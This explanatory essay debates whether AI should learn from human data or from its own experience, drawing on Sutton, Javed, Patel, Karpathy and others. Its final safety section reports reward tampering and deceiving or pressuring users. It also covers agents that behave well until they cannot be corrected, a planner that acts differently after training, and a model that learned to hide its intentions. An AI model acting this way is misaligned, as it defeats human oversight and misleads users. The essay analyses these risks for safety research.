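Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible today because just storing that many weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton expects computers to become about 100 times more efficient in ten years, so he reasons that a 2,000-watt version should be possible now. The founders describe this plan in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* but report no results from the company. Javed also warns that a new approach will almost certainly perform worse than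 existing ones before it performs better.

Both companies favour learning from experience, but they disagree about pre-training. Sequoia says Ineffable's agent will have none, while Javed says developers can do as much as they want, provided the system keeps learning afterwards. Sutton likewise says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He expects future robots to start as copies of experienced robots, since nobody would want to train each one from scratch.

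They may also disagree about simulators. Sequoia says Ineffable's agent is to learn "in a world built to teach it". If that world is a simulation, Sutton would object that it must be tiny compared with the real one. Its designers would also be supplying human knowledge through it, even if the agent never read human text.

### What *The Bitter Lesson* supports

The best-known argument for relying less on human knowledge is Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He reviewed 70 years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and simpler methods that used far more computation for search or learning overtook these programs.

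The history is strong evidence against handwritten rules but weaker evidence against human data. The winning speech systems learned from recordings that people had transcribed, and the winning vision systems learned from pictures that people had labelled. They replaced people's theories of speech and vision with examples of people's judgements. A language model similarly learns grammar from sentences instead of from a linguist's rules.

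For this reason, The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* treats every large language model as an example of the lesson. Sutton considers language models a positive example because training on the internet let them use enormous amounts of computation. But he thinks they may also become a negative one, because the internet is finite and the world is far larger than what people have recorded online.

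Developers could answer that computers can generate more text. Sutton calls this *synthetic data* "a big mistake", and Javed says that it still depends on people, since somebody has to decide which data are worth generating. An engineer who wanted a drone to fly by echolocation, as a bat does, would first have to find experts who knew what its training data should look like, unless the drone learned from its own flights.

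Some systems already do part of this job without people. Absolute Zero writes its own programming exercises, and the Claude agents that beat two researchers at weak-to-strong training designed whole training methods. Deciding what a model should practise may therefore not need human experts for much longer, at least where a computer can score the results. Leaving that decision to AI wouldn't help with the drone unless the simulated echoes were accurate enough.

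Sutton and Silver also worry that human data determine the concepts a system thinks with. Javed gives the example of paradigm shifts, in which someone like Einstein replaces the concepts of a whole field. He argues that a machine has to find new concepts through its own experience, because existing human knowledge is built on the old ones. But he also says Einstein first accumulated that knowledge and then built new abstractions on it. His example therefore supports learning from experience after learning from human data, and gives no reason to leave human data out.

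### The case for starting from people

Dwarkesh Patel followed up his interview with Sutton in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025). He agreed that language models have a serious gap, since they learn nothing while people are using them, which is when they do most of their computing. But he thought imitation could give a model a starting point for learning what works. He pointed out that reinforcement learning had already turned models pre-trained on human text into systems that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

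Patel also extended the comparison with fossil fuels. He argued that people couldn't have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels, so a fuel that runs out can still be a necessary step. AlphaGo, which learned first from human games, and AlphaZero, which did not, both surpassed people at Go. He expected somebody to eventually invent a general learner that needs no human data and outperforms earlier systems, but he didn't think the first AI to surpass people in general ability had to be built that way.

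He also argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous. Next-word prediction can count as reinforcement learning in which each attempt is one word long and the reward depends on how well the model predicted that word. The mathematics allows this description, but the choice of reward matters. Suppose that in a chess position, people move the knight 70% of the time and the bishop 30%. A learner that earned 1 whenever its guess matched a person's move would always guess the knight. To reproduce the 70–30 split, it would need a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's move.

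Even with that reward, two differences remain. First, an imitator is shown the right word each time, whereas a learner told only whether its guess matched would need about 1,000 guesses to find a word it gives a 1 in 1,000 chance. This is a large part of why imitation is fast. Second, the recorded text continues in the same way whatever the model predicts, so the model gets no information about what its own choice would have led to. Sutton's complaint about ground truth therefore still applies.

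Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded to the same interview in a post called *Animals vs Ghosts* (October 2025). Sutton often takes animals as his model because they learn from experience without being shown the right answer. Karpathy objected that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, too soon to have learned by trial and error, because evolution prepared its brain. He called pre-training "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network the start that animals inherit.

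He conceded that language models depend on people throughout their training and are not pure examples of *The Bitter Lesson*. He saw them as more like ghosts than animals, since they are built from the statistics of human documents. He thought further training might make them more like animals, or they might stay as different from animals as aeroplanes are from birds and still change the world.

Sutton answered part of this when he told Sequoia's interviewers that no animal learns movement from examples of the right output, because nobody can tell it how to twitch its muscles. A teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but the child has to discover for herself which tongue movements produce the word. One interviewer replied that squirrels are good at jumping between trees but can't prove theorems, and that she had gone to school to learn to prove them.

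The zebra example shows that useful learning can require a good starting point, but that starting point need not come from people. Evolution gave zebras theirs without any human text, and a computer might find one by running something like evolution in a simulator. The word "Paris" is a better argument for human data, because no experiment in physics or geography would reveal that French people call their capital that. A system that talks to people has to learn their conventions from them, though it could do so through conversation, as children do, instead of from a fixed collection of text. Javed accepts that exposure to human culture should be part of an agent's experience.

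### Speed, final level and necessity

People who argue about leaving out human data are often answering different questions: whether the data make learning faster, whether they lower the level a system finally reaches, and whether a general learner can get anywhere without them. Someone can consistently believe that human data speed up learning but lower its final level, or that a learner can do without them but has no reason to.

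The evidence mostly suggests that AI learns faster when it starts from human data. Imitation made the first reward far easier to find in the 20-step task, and pre-training gave DeepSeek-R1-Zero a similar head start in mathematics. Human data saved little time in Go, where AlphaGo Zero needed less than a day to overtake a network trained on human games. The value of a head start therefore depends heavily on how hard the first reward is to find and how long each attempt takes.

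A head start from human data can fade without ever doing harm. Jones found that in Hex, a program's chance of beating another is roughly its share of their combined training computation. Suppose one program starts with human games that help as much as a fixed amount of computation, and both programs then train equally. As training continued, the first program's chance of winning would fall toward one half but stay above it.

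| Further training for each program, compared with the value of the human games | Chance that the program with human games wins |
|---|---|
| One hundredth as much | 99% |
| The same amount | 67% |
| 100 times as much | 50.2% |

Human data seem essential early in training but hardly matter later. If human games instead made the first program permanently miss a good strategy, its chance of winning would fall below 50% and stay there. Only that result would be evidence that human data lower the final level of play, so researchers need to compare the programs at several amounts of training.

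No published comparison settles whether human data should be left out. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master, but the programs differed in more than their use of human games. DeepSeek-R1, which first imitated some human-style solutions, beat R1-Zero on one mathematics contest and lost to it on another. Ideal policy iteration would reach the best policy from any starting point. A real learner that first copied people, however, may hardly ever try the options people reject, so human data could do lasting harm. But demonstrations can also help a learner explore, as they did for Cai and colleagues' models.

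Ineffable is trying to find out whether a general learner can do without human data. Programs have done so in games, where people supplied the rules and the reward, but none has done so across open-ended subjects. Evolution produced human intelligence without human data, which suggests that this is possible in principle. But evolution took billions of years and a planet full of organisms, so it is weak evidence of what a company can do with a billion dollars.

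The Decoder notes that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, think language models still have a lot of potential. They can hold this view and still accept that Ineffable's plan might work. If human data are cheap and do no lasting harm, a company in a hurry has little reason to leave them out.

### What each view predicts

The views in this dispute imply four different forecasts. Each forecast is more useful when paired with an observation that would count against it, because otherwise people could interpret almost any result as supporting it after the fact.

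| View | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy cannot beat its original | Progress levels off near the best individual humans | A system trained only on demonstrations beats the best individual at a task |
| Imitators know only what the records contain | Progress levels off at what human records jointly contain | Imitators reliably predict experiments that specialists say nobody could predict from existing knowledge |
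| Human data plus trial and error is enough where success can be checked | Progress continues wherever answers can be checked | Systems stall in a subject with cheap, reliable checks despite much more training and varied problems |
| Self-taught systems have no human ceiling | Only the task and the available computation limit progress | A learner without human data stalls well below one that started with them, despite the same reward and ample computation |

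Existing results already count against the forecast that AI will plateau near the level of the best individuals. Models with only pre-training beat individual neuroscientists at recognising real findings in BrainBench, though the experts worked quickly and no one checked whether the single best neuroscientist would have lost. Systems that also learned by trial and error have solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. The forecast is still defensible for models that only imitate people, at tasks where pooling people's knowledge doesn't help.

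The forecast that imitators will plateau at the contents of human records is harder to test. If an imitator correctly predicts a surprising experimental result, a defender of the forecast can say that the records must have contained the answer and that specialists missed it. One success wouldn't refute the forecast, but repeated success on questions that specialists had marked in advance as unpredictable would make this defence less convincing. In *SciPredict*, specialists' judgements of which questions could be answered in advance also helped to predict which ones the models would get right, which gives the forecast some support so far.

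In mathematics this forecast rules out very little, because the axioms are in the records and every theorem follows from them. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of the zeta function. He published a four-page statement with a link to computer code meant to confirm the result. El Español's *La Superinteligencia se acerca y este experto en IA avisa* (2026) treats the proof as a claim that still needs thorough independent verification. If it holds up, it will be strong evidence against a plateau near the best humans, but no evidence against a plateau at what follows from human records.

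Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, concluded from the announcement that models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research and would be superhuman at improving themselves. El Español objects that even a confirmed proof wouldn't show that a model can do autonomous research in any field. A proof checker gives a definite answer, while someone choosing a research project may not learn for months whether they chose well.

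The third forecast is about that difference. Mathematics and programming fit the forecast well, and so do the two AI papers that experts rejected, because the agents that wrote them had no program to score their ideas. Sutton argued in June 2026 that generative AI is good at imitation but can't evaluate its own outputs and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. His claim is too strong where Lean can evaluate the outputs, but it describes the agents' failure fairly well.

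Combinatorics may be a problem for this forecast. Lean can check a proof in combinatorics as reliably as one in algebra, yet AlphaProof solved only a fifth of past Olympiad problems in the subject. AlphaProof may have lacked good practice problems. If later systems had plenty of them and still made no progress, a reliable check would do less to ensure progress than the forecast assumes.

The forecast for self-taught systems has the least evidence, because nobody has demonstrated a broad learner that teaches itself. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones suggests that such a system can stall at particular skills even while it improves overall. Javed warns that results will get worse before they get better, so early failures won't count for much and the forecast needs a date by which to judge it. Sutton hopes to have a new generation of continual learning methods within a couple of years. If,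 in 2030, Oak Lab's agents still forget old skills when they learn new ones, that will count against his plan, though Silver's might still work.

### Whether imitators are safer

The choice of training method also matters for safety. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that a good imitator does roughly what a person would do in its place, and a person would be very unlikely to wipe out humanity. A reinforcement learner does whatever earns the most reward, whether or not a person would do it.

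The idea can be put as a bound. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the imitator and the person give to any set of possible behaviours. Then

probability that the imitator causes a disaster ≤ probability that the person would + d.

If the person's probability is one in a billion and d is one in a thousand, the bound is still about one in a thousand. The imitator therefore has to be extremely accurate about things people almost never do, but the training objective barely penalizes errors of this kind. Giving a 0.1% probability to something people never do raises the cross-entropy by only about 0.0014 bits. More data should shrink the error, but mainly in situations like those in the records.

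Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an imitator could be dangerous. In most of them, part of the system takes over its behaviour to pursue its own goals. For example, a network might learn to predict people through an internal planner that predicts accurately during training and later does something else. Cohen and Hutter find these scenarios implausible because training rewards only prediction, so it gives a planner with its own goals no advantage over one that simply predicts. Critics can reply that training also puts such a planner at little disadvantage if it behaves identically until training ends.

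Accurate imitations of one harmless person might also be less harmless in large numbers. A million copies working together at 100 times human speed could do things that no individual could, and nobody has records of how a person would behave in that position.

The safety argument weakens as developers move a system away from what people do, which is also how they make it better than people. Some methods are safer than others. Low-temperature sampling makes common choices more common, so it should usually make rare, destructive ones rarer. Reinforcement learning can make a rare action common if the action earns a high reward. Today's leading chatbots were trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, so Cohen and Hutter's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to them.

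Steven Byrnes thinks the danger is much greater for the agents that Silver and Sutton want to build. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with them that powerful AI will probably learn mainly by reinforcement, but he objects to the rewards they propose, which would combine measurements such as heart rate with the user's feedback. A capable agent could score well by tampering with the measurements, or by deceiving or pressuring the user into giving good feedback.

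Silver and Sutton expect people to correct the reward when something goes wrong. Byrnes replies that this works only while people can see the mistakes and the agent can't stop them from intervening. An agent that knows which behavior its developers will correct has a reason to behave well until they can no longer correct it. OpenAI's programming model showed a much weaker version of this problem when it learned to hide its intentions.

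Byrnes also warns against taking comfort from the apparent kindness of today's chatbots. Much of it comes from imitating people, which a learner with no human data would not do. He expects such a learner to be indifferent to people by default. Children, who also learn from rewards, usually grow up caring about others. Byrnes attributes this partly to social instincts built into the brain's reward system, but nobody yet knows how to write those instincts as a reward for a machine.
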